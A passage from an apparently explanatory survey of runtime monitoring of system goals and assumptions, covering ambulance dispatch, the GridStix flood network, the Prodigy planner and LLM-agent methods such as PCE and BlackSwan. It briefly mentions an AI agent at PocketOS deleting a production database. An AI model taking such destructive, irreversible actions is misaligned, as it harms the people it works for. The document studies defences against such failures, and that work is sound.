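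On six flights under controlled conditions in Virginia, the helicopter made 33 autonomous landings without a safety problem. When someone drove a golf cart into the landing area, the software broke off the approach. The helicopter then flew 15 times in the Californian desert, mostly to support Marines on exercise, and made another 46 autonomous landings at sites that had not been prepared for the test.

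At one site, Marines had laid out sandbags to show the pilot where to land, which is standard practice. The software treated the sandbags as obstacles and chose a different spot, so the safety pilot took over. At other sites, the software counted anything 11 inches high as a hazard, so it rejected them over small shrubs and tumbleweeds. A pilot would have known that the wind from the rotor would blow many of these plants away. On one flight, the safety pilot had to land manually to deliver water.

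None of the software's decisions would have been unsafe. Its false assumptions made it too cautious, partly because the developers had given this demonstration system a large safety margin. Senior naval officers still agreed unanimously that it could not yet make decisions reserved for qualified pilots.

The developers had instead worried that dust raised by the helicopter in the desert would block the laser sensor and cause the software to abandon good landings. But the helicopter landed successfully even when the safety pilot considered the dust a full brownout, in which a crew can no longer see the ground.

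## Monitoring obstacles while an ambulance dispatch system runs

Obstacle analysis before launch identifies what could go wrong, but engineers need monitoring to detect when it does. In 1995 Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed monitoring whether a running system still meets its requirements, since its surroundings can change after launch. *Reconciling System Requirements and Runtime Behavior* (Feather, Fickas and colleagues, 1998) combined this idea with KAOS. Engineers use each goal to decide what to measure and prepare responses in advance, and the running system applies one of them when it detects a violation. A later tool, ReqMon, generated monitors from obstacles and raised alerts. Other researchers monitor claims, the recorded reasons for choosing one design over another.

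Most real services can tolerate some failures. An ambulance service that aims to reach 95% of incidents on time has reason to change its software if the share of late ambulances grows, but not because one ambulance is late. *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2017) presents a system that measures how often each obstacle occurs, calculates the effect on the top goals, and switches to other countermeasures when a top goal is met too rarely. A 40-page journal version with the same title (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2019) also uses ambulance dispatch as its test case.

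### Why not rely on experts' estimates?

Before launch, engineers have to ask experts how likely each obstacle is. Cailliau (2018), in the doctoral thesis *Software Requirements Engineering*, reports the answers of five experienced emergency medical technicians in Brussels. One question was how often the data terminal in an ambulance is switched off. Three technicians gave 0% as the most likely value, one gave 1% and one gave 67%. The recorded figure was 33%, far above the average answer of about 14%.

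All five also answered 0% for an ambulance taking another ambulance's order, which was one of the main problems in London in 1992. The answer may be right for Brussels, but Cailliau found it surprising and recommended checking it before removing the obstacle from the model.

Even a good estimate can become outdated. For example, traffic jams are more common at rush hour, and tired crews forget to press buttons. The best countermeasure can therefore change during the day.

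### True, false or inconclusive

Suppose the obstacle is that someone reports an incident and no ambulance arrives within 14 minutes. Five minutes after the call, with no ambulance on the scene, it is too early to say whether the obstacle has occurred. The monitors therefore give one of three answers:

- **True:** the obstacle condition is satisfied, whatever happens next. Here, 14 minutes have passed without an ambulance.
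- **False:** the condition can no longer be satisfied. An ambulance has arrived in time.
- **Inconclusive:** either outcome is still possible.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde took this three-valued technique from earlier work by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. It gives a definite answer as early as possible. Some other techniques merge "false" and "inconclusive", so every incident still waiting for an ambulance would count as one where the obstacle did not occur, and the measured rate would be too low.

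A program turns each obstacle's formula into a small state machine that reads the observations one at a time. The time needed to build the machine can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so the engineers build each machine once, before launch. At runtime, starting another check only requires a new pointer to the machine's initial state.

### From single checks to a rate

An obstacle can begin at any moment, so the system starts a new check for every obstacle at each observation. In the worked example, from a flood-warning system, dust can spoil the measurement of a river's depth. The obstacle is dust that lasts two seconds, which means dust in three observations in a row when the system observes once per second.

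The system also records its state, meaning the combination of facts it observes, when each check starts. In the example, there is dust in states A and B, which differ in some other respect, and no dust in state C.

| Observation | State | Dust? | Result of the check started here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Yes | True at observation 2 |
| 1 | B | Yes | False at observation 3 |
| 2 | B | Yes | False at observation 3 |
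| 3 | C | No | False at once |
| 4 | C | No | False at once |
| 5 | A | Yes | False at observation 7 |
| 6 | A | Yes | False at observation 7 |
| 7 | C | No | False at once |

For each state, the system divides the number of true checks by the total number of true and false checks, ignoring inconclusive ones. After observation 7, this gives 1/3 for state A, 0/2 for B and 0/3 for C. The obstacle's satisfaction rate is the highest of these ratios, 33%. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde get 50% because they count the check started at observation 6 as inconclusive, but it became false when the dust cleared at observation 7.

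The rate is therefore a worst case, not an average. Only one of the eight checks, or 12.5%, was true. Taking the highest ratio is cautious because it assumes the system could be in its most vulnerable state. But it can give too much weight to a state that rarely occurs, so Cailliau suggests weighting states by the time the system spends in them.

### How many observations are enough?

A rate based on eight checks means little. If the true rate p is around 20%, and engineers want to measure it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the standard formula for the number of observations n gives:

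n = (1.96 / 0.01)² × p × (1 − p) ≈ 6,146

At one observation per second, this takes at least an hour and 42 minutes. It takes longer if the system is only sometimes in the state with the highest ratio, because only checks started in that state count. After half an hour, the margin is about two percentage points. The real margins are probably wider, because the formula treats the checks as independent, while checks started a second apart share most of their observations.

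Collecting more data also makes recent changes harder to see, because old results outweigh new ones. If the obstacle was present in 5 of the first 10 checks and in all of the next 10, the measured rate rises from 50% to 75%. If it was present in 5 of the first 1,000 checks and in all of the next 10, the rate rises only from 0.5% to about 1.5%, even if the obstacle is now present all the time. Cailliau's remedy is to keep only recent checks, for example the last 100. By the same formula, a 20% rate measured from 100 checks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so engineers have to give up some accuracy to get a rate that reacts quickly.

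Random variation can also look like a real problem. In a simulation of the flood-warning system, it pushed the top goal below its required rate for two seconds. This had no consequences because the system decides only every five minutes whether to change anything.

### From obstacles to the top goal

Before launch, a program works out which leaf obstacles (the most specific ones in an obstacle tree) would defeat each top goal, alone or in combination. It stores these combinations as a decision diagram, which branches on one obstacle at a time until it is clear whether the goal fails. At runtime the system only inserts the measured rates and calculates the result.

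In the flood-warning example, either of two obstacles makes the depth reading inaccurate. The air is dusty in 5% of cases, and the sensor picks up a false echo in 2%. The reading is wrong if there is dust, or if there is no dust but a false echo:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069

The goal therefore fails in 6.9% of cases and holds in 93.1%. If the engineers require 95%, the system has to look for better countermeasures. (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde write that a required rate of 92% would call for a change, but 93.1% is above that.)

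Many moderate rates can combine into a very low one for the top goal. In Cailliau's model of the Brussels service, the goal that every incident is resolved had a required rate of 95%. Without countermeasures, the rate calculated from estimates based on Cailliau's own experience was 6.2%. This is the share of incidents in which nothing goes wrong, and Cailliau considers it realistic. Seventeen obstacles were each enough to push the rate below 95%.

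### Obstacles that occur together

The calculation assumes that different obstacles are independent. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.02 is correct only if false echoes are as common in clean air as in dusty air. The depth goal would hold in 93% of cases if dust and false echoes never occurred together, and in 95% if every false echo came with dust. The assumption makes little difference here because either obstacle alone is enough to make the goal fail.

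Whether obstacles are independent can matter much more when a goal fails only if two of them coincide. In another of Cailliau's examples, a cooling system for spent nuclear fuel can lose power if the main supply is down (a 5% rate) and the diesel generator fails (1%). If these are independent, both happen in 0.05% of cases, or one in 2,000. But an earthquake could cause both. If the generator failed only when the main supply was down, both would happen in 1% of cases, 20 times as often.

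The decision diagram does correctly handle a single obstacle that appears in several places. Suppose a power cut with a rate of 4% stops both a valve and a pump. The diagram counts the power cut once and gives a success rate of 96%. Multiplying the success rates of the two parts would give 92.2%, as if there were two separate power cuts.

Different obstacles with a common cause remain a problem. Cailliau writes that experts have to check carefully that obstacles are independent, and acknowledges that the method ignores cases where one obstacle makes another more likely, as happened in London. Monitoring doesn't solve this, because the system measures how often each obstacle occurs, but not how often obstacles occur together.

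The result is also a calculated rate, not an observed share of cases. Each obstacle's rate comes from the state in which that obstacle is most common, and these may be different states. This could make the calculated rate for the goal too low, or obstacles that tend to occur together could make it too high.

### Choosing countermeasures by cost

If a top goal falls below its required rate, the system chooses from countermeasures that engineers prepared before launch, each with a cost. It rules out combinations whose members conflict with each other. From the rest, it picks the combination with the lowest total cost that brings every top goal up to its required rate. If several have the same lowest cost, it picks the one that gives the highest rate.

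The flood-warning example has six countermeasures, which give 64 possible combinations. With none of them, the top goal has a rate of 52%, below the required 80%. Eight combinations meet the requirement, at costs from 2 to 4, and the system selects one that costs 2 and achieves 81%. Another combination costs 4 but achieves only 77%, so a higher cost doesn't always bring a higher rate.

The system tries every combination of countermeasures, and each additional countermeasure doubles the number of combinations. With 20 countermeasures, there would be more than a million. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde expect that a better search method could reduce the work. If no combination is good enough, the system can ask a person to step in.

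Each countermeasure has one procedure that turns it on and another that turns it off. In a simulation of the flood-warning system, the ultrasound sensor that measured the river's speed began to fail, so the system switched to a camera. An hour later the camera's images had become too noisy, and the system switched back. Cailliau concedes that these procedures hide the difficulty of changing software safely while it is running. The calculation also leaves out the resources needed to make the switch.

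### The Brussels simulation

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tested the system on a simulated ambulance service in Brussels, using a model based on the earlier analysis of the London system. The model had 44 goals and 158 leaf obstacles. Some obstacles appear several times, once for each ambulance, and the monitors' logic cannot express a condition about "any ambulance".

Building the 158 monitors took about ten seconds. While the simulation ran, the system checked 351 basic facts every second, such as whether a particular ambulance was at the scene. It updated the monitors and recalculated the rates of two top goals. Every five minutes, it compared these rates with the required ones.

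The simulated service had 15 ambulances and ten incidents at a time, and ambulances reached 100 incidents in a four-hour run. The real service had about 25 ambulances and 250 incidents a day. A second program simulated everyone outside the dispatch software, for example by driving the ambulances and pressing the buttons on their terminals. The simulation covered three scenarios.

During rush hour, more ambulances got stuck in traffic, both on the way to incidents and on the way to hospitals, and the top goal was met less often than required. The system responded by sending another ambulance when the first one was stuck and by allowing more time for the journey to the hospital. The rate then recovered. However, part of the recovery came from a lower standard, because allowing more time changed the goal but not the software, and did not get patients to the hospital any sooner.

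During the day, crews prefer to return to their station between incidents, so the second top goal was to avoid sending ambulances that were already on the road. Its required rate was 50% at night and 80% during the day. When the higher rate took effect, the system replaced its ambulance allocation component with one that looks first for ambulances at a station. A change in the requirement, rather than in the environment, prompted this replacement. The new rule could conflict with fast arrival, since the nearest free ambulance may be on the road.

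Late at night and early in the morning, crews more often forgot to press the buttons that report their status. The system turned on software that automatically detects when an ambulance leaves and when it reaches the scene. The rate at which the affected goal was met then rose back above the required level.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde conclude that the choice of countermeasures kept the goals satisfied, although the goals recovered only after a delay. Finding the best combination took about two minutes, which was about 20 minutes for the simulated service because the simulation ran at ten times real speed. A real service would wait only the two minutes, plus the time needed to collect enough observations.

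The simulation is good evidence that the software works and can handle a model of this size on an ordinary laptop, but much weaker evidence that the method would help a real ambulance service. The researchers decided when each obstacle would become more common, and all the obstacles were already in the model. The simulated crews also accepted every change in procedure, whereas London's crews and stations had often ignored the software's instructions.

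Monitoring can reveal errors in the obstacle analysis as well as changes in the world. Some measured rates were surprising, and on inspection the cause was a mistake in the specification, such as a missing condition or an unrealistic time limit. This benefit depends less on how realistic the simulation was.

### Conditions the monitor cannot observe

The monitor queries the dispatch software's database to find out whether an ambulance is at the scene. This was simple in the simulation. In London, however, the database was wrong, so a monitor that relied on it would have repeated its errors.

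The difficulty is clearest when a crew forgets to press the button that reports its arrival. To detect this, the monitor needs another source for the ambulance's location, such as satellite positioning. Automatic arrival detection, the countermeasure, would need the same information. The service could use a reliable source all the time, unless it is expensive, but with an unreliable one neither the monitor nor the countermeasure will work well.

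Other conditions are not recorded in any database. No sensor detects that a crew is lost but believes it is on the right road, or that a caller gave the wrong address. Most runtime monitoring methods share this limitation. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) points out that runtime verification usually assumes the monitor can observe everything relevant.

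Measuring rates also requires events that repeat. An ambulance service handles hundreds of incidents a day, so it can tolerate the first few late arrivals and learn from them. The PocketOS agent deleted the production database only once. A three-valued monitor could have reported the deletion, but the data would have been gone before there was a rate to measure.

### Obstacles that nobody listed

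The system monitors only obstacles that someone has identified and written as formulas, and it chooses only from countermeasures that someone has prepared. If crews began to fail in a way that isn't in the model, every measured rate could look normal while patients waited. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde acknowledge this at the end of their paper and suggest that machine learning might help with such "unknown unknowns" by identifying new obstacles and ways to resolve them while the system runs.

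Cailliau's thesis proposes, as future work, measuring the top goal directly and comparing the result with the rate calculated from the obstacles. Suppose the calculated rate of on-time arrivals is 93%, but the measured rate is only 80%. Something missing from the model may be delaying ambulances, and engineers can look for it in the records of the late cases. The gap could also arise because known obstacles coincide more or less often than the calculation assumes, so it would be a reason to investigate but not proof of a new obstacle.

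## Monitoring the reasons behind a choice in flood sensors and planning software

The monitors in the ambulance simulation triggered a change only when the service met a goal too rarely. But a system can also meet its goals with an option that is no longer the best one. For example, a river sensor may use a powerful radio link because engineers expected a weaker one to fail. If the weaker link would work, the sensor still meets its goals but drains its battery faster than necessary. To detect this, a monitor has to check the reason for the choice, which here is the expectation that the weaker link would fail.

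### GridStix

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde based their example on GridStix, an experimental flood-warning network. Versions ran on the River Ribble in north-west England and the River Dee in north Wales. *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems* (Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues, 2012) describes the Ribble network as 14 nodes, which were small computers with sensors for the river's depth and flow. The nodes shared the work of predicting floods and passed their results downstream to a gateway node, which sent them to Lancaster University. Predictions were more accurate when more nodes contributed. The nodes ran on batteries and solar panels.

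The engineers had three choices to make, each with a cheaper and a more dependable option:

- **Radio:** WiFi has a longer range than Bluetooth, so data can take more routes to the gateway if a node fails. It also uses more power.
- **Routing:** In laboratory tests, routes with the fewest hops between nodes suffered less from node failures than the shortest routes, but cost the most distant nodes more power.
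- **Image processing:** Either one node or several could process the camera images that show how fast the surface is moving.

The best setup for the sensor network depends on the state of the river. When the river was quiet, the engineers gave priority to saving power. In a flood, water and debris can destroy nodes, so the engineers gave priority to fault tolerance and accuracy. For floods they chose WiFi, routes with the fewest hops, and several nodes to process the images.

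These choices relied on laboratory results. The engineers could not be sure the results would hold on the Ribble, where the river banks, rain and trees absorbed radio signals.

### Claims and how to monitor them

Welsh, Sawyer and Bencomo, in *Towards Requirements Aware Systems* (2011), therefore attached a claim to each choice, recording the uncertain assumption behind it. The flood configuration had three claims:

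- Bluetooth is too risky.
- The shortest routes are too risky.
- Processing images on a single node is not accurate enough.

Each claim is a reason for rejecting the cheaper option. If it is false, the network may be wasting power.

No sensor can measure "too risky", so the engineers split the claim into smaller ones until they reached conditions that software could check. By the formula in Bencomo and colleagues' paper, Bluetooth is too risky as long as both of these are true:

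- The river is dangerous, because its depth is above a safe level or will soon exceed it.
- Bluetooth splits up the network more than WiFi does, or there is too little data to rule this out.

The paper's text differs slightly from the formula, since it treats the claim as disproved if any one of the measurable conditions is false. The formula is more cautious because, when the river is dangerous, it keeps WiFi until there is enough evidence for Bluetooth.

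### The switching rule

The engineers' model lists *soft goals*, qualities a system can have to varying degrees, such as energy efficiency. Each option can "make" a soft goal (satisfy it completely), help it, leave it unaffected, hurt it or "break" it (prevent it completely). In the model, Bluetooth hurts fault tolerance. While the claim "Bluetooth is too risky" holds, this effect strengthens from "hurt" to "break". If monitoring shows the claim is false, the effect becomes neutral.

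The rule in Welsh, Sawyer and Bencomo's short paper *Run-time Resolution of Uncertainty* is to choose the option with the highest total effect on the soft goals. The paper doesn't assign numbers to the effects, so the table uses illustrative values of −2 for "break", −1 for "hurt", 0 for neutral and 1 for "help".

| Option | Energy efficiency | Fault tolerance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | −1 | 1 | 0 |
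| Bluetooth, while the claim holds | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Bluetooth, once the claim is false | 1 | 0 | 1 |

WiFi is the better choice as long as the claim holds. Once the claim is false, Bluetooth becomes the better choice, and the software replaces the WiFi component with the Bluetooth one while the network is running.

The rule gives every soft goal the same weight, so the claim has to express the engineers' priorities as well as a fact. Welsh, Sawyer and Bencomo's poster of the same title describes claims as a way to "force" the choice of the more resilient configuration. Combining the two is a weakness, because when the factual assumption proves false, the rule also drops the priority. Bluetooth might still be somewhat less reliable than WiFi, and the engineers might still prefer WiFi in a flood for that reason.

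### What switching achieved

By the time of the experiments the Ribble network was no longer running, so Welsh and colleagues used a simulator built from several months of its data. They measured how long the network kept enough nodes connected to return a result. In 2011 they reported that monitoring the claims typically extended this time by about 5%. They considered the gain small and wanted further tests of whether it justified the added complexity.

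In the 2012 experiment, the gain was larger in sunny conditions. Bencomo and colleagues simulated the same sequence of river levels under different amounts of cloud, which determines how much power the solar panels supply. Monitoring the claims brought no benefit when cloud cover was above about 40%. At 30%, the network lasted about 250 hours with monitoring instead of 180, because it switched from WiFi to Bluetooth during high flow and floods.

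The experiment shows that replacing a mistaken design choice can save a lot of power under some conditions. It doesn't show whether the flood predictions remained as accurate, because the researchers reported only how long the network lasted. Evidence about a rejected option is also hard to collect, since a network that uses WiFi collects little data about Bluetooth. If the Bluetooth data came mostly from quiet periods, they might be a poor guide to how Bluetooth performs in a flood.

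Recorded claims can be useful even without a monitor. *Tracing Requirements for Adaptive Systems using Claims* (Welsh, Bencomo and Sawyer, 2011) gives the example of a navigation app that tells drivers which lane to take whenever it has a GPS signal. The recorded reason is the claim that GPS is accurate enough for this. If testers keep hearing wrong lane instructions, the engineers can trace the problem back to that claim and revise it.

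### Claims that are partly true

A claim that can only be true or false may make a system switch back and forth needlessly. *Run-Time Model Evaluation for Requirements Model-Driven Self-Adaptation* (Welsh and Bencomo, 2012) describes a video service that streams in higher quality because its designers expect fewer than 100 simultaneous users. If the number of users hovered around 100 all evening, and the claim became true again each time the number fell below 100, the service would keep changing the picture quality.

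*Relaxing claims* (Ramirez, Cheng and colleagues, 2012) addresses this by combining claims with RELAX, a language for requirements that allow some leeway. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2010) defines the language using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. For the video service, the degree of truth could be 1 up to 100 users and fall steadily to 0 at 120. At 105 users it would be 0.75, and the service could keep the higher quality. Unlike a satisfaction rate, which measures how often something happens, the degree of truth measures how far conditions have moved from what the designers assumed.

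Ramirez and colleagues tested the combination on a network that copies data to remote sites and has to limit costs and the risk of losing data. The network tolerated minor unexpected conditions that could otherwise have triggered an adaptation, which reduced the overhead of adapting. However, any such tolerance also makes a system slower to react to a small change that turns out to be permanent.

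### Planning software that remembers rejected options

In GridStix, people wrote down the reasons for each choice, but a planning program can record its own. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, added this ability to a planner called Prodigy. They focused on plans that take hours or days to prepare, such as those for a large military operation, because the world may change in that time.

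A planner cannot observe everything, so Prodigy monitors only the facts that influenced its decisions about which action to use, which objects to use it on and which new subgoals to add. Planning programs had monitored the preconditions of chosen actions since the early 1970s. Veloso and colleagues also monitored the conditions of actions that the planner had rejected.

Suppose Washington is the better place to land a helicopter, but it is foggy, so the planner chooses Pittsburgh, where the weather is clear. Then the fog in Washington lifts. A precondition check misses this change because the Pittsburgh plan would still work, but a monitor on Washington's weather detects that the reason for rejecting the better option no longer applies.

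The table shows how different changes can affect a plan. The last row is an added example.

| Fact | Why the planner watches it | Change | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather in Pittsburgh | The plan is to land there | Fog arrives | Switch to another option |
| Weather in Washington | Fog ruled out landing there | The fog lifts | Switch back to Washington |
| Packages in Pittsburgh | The plan is to load all of them | Another package arrives | Add a step to load it |
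| Location of a truck | The plan includes driving it to the depot | Someone else drives it there | Remove that step |

A change in a monitored fact is a reason to reconsider the current plan, but switching may not be worthwhile if, for instance, most of that plan is finished. Veloso and colleagues were still developing a method for deciding whether to switch.

Their main experiment used an artificial task with a chain of up to 30 steps. Each step needed the previous step's result and either of two resources, but only the first resource was available at the start. During planning, the researchers made the second resource available and supplied the result that the final step needed, so the plan needed only that step. With monitors, the planner detected the change and finished sooner. It saved less time when the change came late, because it had already done much of the planning.

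This experiment doesn't isolate the value of watching rejected options. The first resource was still available, so the original plan could also have gone straight to its final step, and a monitor on that plan alone would have been enough. A second experiment tested a different case, in which the resource in the current plan disappeared and the planner could not restore it. The planner switched to the other resource when it had monitors, but without them it produced a plan that could not work. The argument for watching rejected options therefore depends more on cases like the Washington landing than on the measurements.

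### What to record, and how many monitors result

| | GridStix | Prodigy |
|---|---|---|
| Who records the reasons | Engineers, before launch | The planner, while it plans |
| What they record | The options, their effects on each soft goal, the deciding claims and the measurable conditions behind them | The conditions of chosen and rejected actions, and the objects involved |
| Number of monitors | Few: three claims for the flood configuration, with four measurable conditions behind the Bluetooth claim | Many: grows with the number of steps and of alternatives at each step |
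| Reasons it leaves out | Assumptions that nobody recorded as claims | Differences in cost between actions |

Once people have described every action and its preconditions, they don't have to do any extra work to get Prodigy's reasons. An LLM agent usually has no such description, so someone would have to extract its assumptions from the text it generates.

In the artificial task, with 30 steps and two resources, the planner considers up to 60 versions of the steps, one for each pairing of step and resource. Each version has two conditions, so there can be up to 120 monitors. With ten resources, there could be up to 600. Many of these monitors check the same facts, so the number of different facts rises only from 32 to 40. The ambulance simulation had 158 monitors.

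Recording every reason could swamp the system. Veloso and colleagues found that sensing added little overhead in their simple experiments, but they acknowledged that a large set of monitors could change this. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* objects to programs that replan as soon as any precondition fails. A traffic jam on a road the driver will reach in several hours may clear by then, and monitoring itself uses resources.

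Prodigy limits the load by ignoring facts that played no part in a decision. Users can also have it check the world only every few planning cycles. Ranking the monitors by importance was still in development in 1998. Dannenhauer and Cox (2018) connected such monitors to a system that interprets what a program perceives, so that the system would be sensitive to changes that matter to the plan. Cooksey's doctoral thesis (2019) applied plans that include their rationale to teams of robots, whose central planner inevitably makes assumptions about what each robot will encounter.

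In GridStix, engineers use claims only for choices they are uncertain about, which keeps the number of claims down. They can split a claim into smaller ones until they reach a condition they can measure, a condition they take as given, or a risk they accept. Only the measurable conditions need monitors, and Welsh and Bencomo recommend starting with the claims the engineers are least confident in. In the video example, the number of users is a good candidate for monitoring because it is a prediction and easy to count.

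Monitoring only the assumptions people doubt saves effort, but it misses false assumptions that nobody doubts. The developers at PocketOS, for example, would have had no reason to record the limits of their domain-management token as uncertain, so such a monitor would not have covered those limits.

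## Asking language models what a plan assumes and how it could be wrong

Unlike the planner Prodigy, an LLM agent keeps no record of its reasons, but it generates text about what it is doing, and people can question the agent. Researchers have extracted assumptions from that text, had agents check their own next action for faults, and had models draft lists of assumptions or hazards for engineers.

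### Extracting assumptions from an agent's reasoning

In *From Assumptions to Actions*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with simulated household robots. Two LLM agents share a task, such as finding food and putting it on a coffee table. Each agent sees only part of the house and can't see inside closed cupboards.

When such an agent weighs its options, its reasoning text tends to link each action to a single guess. It might check the bathroom cabinet, for instance, because there could be something useful inside. It doesn't compare the guesses with each other or notice when two of them conflict. The researchers' system, PCE, adds this comparison. Its name stands for its three parts:

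1. **Planner.** The model receives the goal, the progress so far, recent messages and the available actions. It chooses an action and explains why.
2. **Composer.** A further call to the model picks the uncertain statements out of that explanation and arranges them in a tree. At each fork, one assumption is either true or false. The most uncertain and most consequential assumptions come first. If the explanation contains no more useful ones, the model proposes new ones. After at most three assumptions, each branch ends in an action.
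3. **Evaluator.** Another call scores every branch, and the agent carries out the action with the highest score.

The score U of a branch is:

U = L × G − λC

L is the likelihood that all the assumptions on the branch are true. G is how much the action would advance the goal if they are true. C is the effort of trying the action, which depends on the walking distance or the length of the message, and λ is the weight on C (1 in the experiments).

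Sending a message to the other agent, Bob, is also an action, so the agent uses the same formula to choose between acting and asking. Suppose the food may be in the living room, and if it isn't, Bob may know where it is. With illustrative scores, searching the living room might get 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.18, and asking Bob 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.22. The agent would ask, even though the assumptions behind asking are less likely to be true, because the formula subtracts only 0.05 for sending a message, compared with 0.3 for walking to the living room.

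The formula scores each branch separately, so an action that would work on several branches scores no higher, even though that action would be the safer choice.

### What the tree adds

Seo and colleagues compared PCE with four other systems, which rely more on messages between agents. In the C-WAH benchmark, agents try to finish a household task in as few steps as possible. In TDW-MAT, they try to deliver ten objects within a time limit. The table gives PCE's result and the best rival's.

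| Model | C-WAH: steps needed | TDW-MAT: objects delivered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42.8 (rival: 46.8) | 87.5% (rival: 81.3%) |
| GPT-OSS:20B | 49.6 (rival: 53.9) | 81.3% (rival: 73.3%) |
| Gemma3:4B | 59.2 (rival: 62.6) | 70.8% (rival: 67.5%) |

Removing parts of the system shows where the gain comes from. With GPT-4o mini, the Planner alone needed 46.7 steps in C-WAH, about as many as the best rival and far fewer than the other three, which needed 60 to 64. Adding the tree and the scoring cut the steps by about another 8% but used two thirds more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The system needed 46.8 steps without the Composer and 47.3 without the Evaluator, so neither part helped without the other. These averages come from only ten household tasks and are reported without a margin of error.

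The reasoning text was clearly useful. When the Composer had to build its tree without the Planner's explanation, the system needed 56.5 steps.

With GPT-4o mini, PCE also sent fewer messages, averaging 1.7 per C-WAH task compared with 6 to 10 for the competing methods. In a small study with 12 human partners, tasks took 72 steps with PCE, compared with 76 when the agent never sent messages and 114 when it sent one before every physical action.

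Experts judged 80.6% of the Composer's assumptions valid. Assumptions that the Composer had added itself only had to be plausible in the situation to count as valid. The figure also doesn't account for important assumptions that were missing, because the experts didn't count them.

The Evaluator's scores are rough. On a scale from 1 to 5, they differed from experts' scores by an average of 0.91 points for likelihood and 1.10 for gain. Seo and colleagues call this strong alignment, but a program that always answered 3 would be off by only 1.2 points on average if the experts' scores were spread evenly over the scale.

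The Composer can extract only assumptions the Planner has stated, so it is important that the Composer can also add its own. In one case, the Planner proposed walking to a distant kitchen for more food. The Composer added that Bob might already have emptied the kitchen, and the agent first delivered the item it was holding.

### Plans that treat guesses as facts

PCE keeps each guess separate and gives it a likelihood. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a model instead builds its guesses into the plan. The two tasks were to find a coin in a nine-room building without a map and to move a household object between rooms whose contents were hidden but realistic.

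"Aggressive" agents filled in every missing fact and planned all the way to the goal, while "conservative" agents planned only as far as their observations allowed. Some agents wrote the plan directly. Others described the world in PDDL, a formal planning language, and had a conventional planning program calculate the plan. The models were Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

Both kinds of agent solved a similar share of the problems, but at different costs:

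- Without any hints about the building, aggressive agents attempted far more actions that failed, and saved few calls to the model.
- With statistics such as "in 86% of cases, room 2 is directly east of room 1", aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer calls than conservative ones. They still failed more often.

An exception was the household task in PDDL, where the conservative agents failed more often.

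In the coin task, more than half of the aggressive agents' direct plans used a connection between rooms that the agent had never observed. In the PDDL descriptions, at least 30% of the connections were unobserved. When the instructions allowed only observed facts, both figures fell almost to zero. At least in this simple setting, then, the models could separate observations from assumptions, but did so only when told to. A program can also find the assumptions in a PDDL description by comparing it with the log of observations, and the results could serve as a list to monitor.

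Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treated the statistics nearly as facts. The format may be part of the reason, since a conventional PDDL description either includes a connection or leaves it out, and can't express a figure like 86%. The statistics were accurate in every experiment because the researchers calculated them from the same set of problems. Huang and colleagues infer that wrong statistics would be harmful, but they did not test this.

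A false assumption does little harm in these tasks. If there is no door to the east, the simulator rejects the move and the agent stays put. Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning where failures are serious or irreversible. They also tested agents that start aggressively and become conservative after several failures, which reduced failed attempts in some cases. This approach wouldn't help if the first failure were irreversible, such as deleting a database.

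### Looking for evidence against an action

An agent can check several conditions before acting and still miss the one that matters. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and correctly reads the guest list on the invitation, but one guest had cancelled by text message. Every check supports the action because the agent looks only at the evidence it used to form its plan.

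Their system, BlackSwan, has the agent look for evidence that the action is wrong. Whenever the agent proposes code that would change something, the system holds the code back and takes the agent through three steps:

1. **Expect.** The model states what this action should achieve. The statement covers only this action, so that unfinished parts of the task don't count against it.
2. **Suspect.** The model lists up to five specific ways in which the action could be wrong. Each suspicion must concern a particular part of the code, such as a variable, and the model must be able to test it by reading data.
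3. **Test.** The model looks for evidence on each suspicion. It may read anything but change nothing. It then marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred, which means that no available evidence can settle it.

If even one suspicion is confirmed, the code is blocked and the agent drafts a replacement. In the dinner example, the suspicion might be that someone on the guest list did not attend, and the test would be to search the user's messages.

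The prompt for the second step suggests possible problems to look for: the action may affect the wrong object, cover only part of a set, use a wrong value or not match the wording of the task, or something already in the environment may change its effect. The model has to complete its list before it looks at any new data. Oh and colleagues argue that it would otherwise tend to raise only doubts that seem easy to settle.

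Some of the rules favour finishing the task over caution. Deferred suspicions don't block an action. After three redrafts, the system runs the last version even if the model has confirmed a suspicion about it. The limit on redrafts prevents endless loops in a benchmark, but before an irreversible deletion it would be safer to stop and ask a person.

### Gains and costs

The main test used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as payments and messages. The table shows the share of 417 difficult tasks that agents completed. ACCORD, an earlier method, checks whether an action's conditions hold and approves the action unless it finds a violation.

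| Model | No checking | ACCORD | BlackSwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.4% | 63.5% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 8.6% | 27.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0% | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5% | 76.7% | 83.5% |

Oh and colleagues had to rebuild ACCORD from its description. ACCORD's developers reported 69.8% for the first model, still about 15 points below BlackSwan. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, BlackSwan raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%.

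More reasoning alone did not produce the same benefit. Qwen3.5-27B has an optional mode in which it generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. BlackSwan completed 81.5% of the difficult AppWorld tasks with this mode off, more than any other method did with it on.

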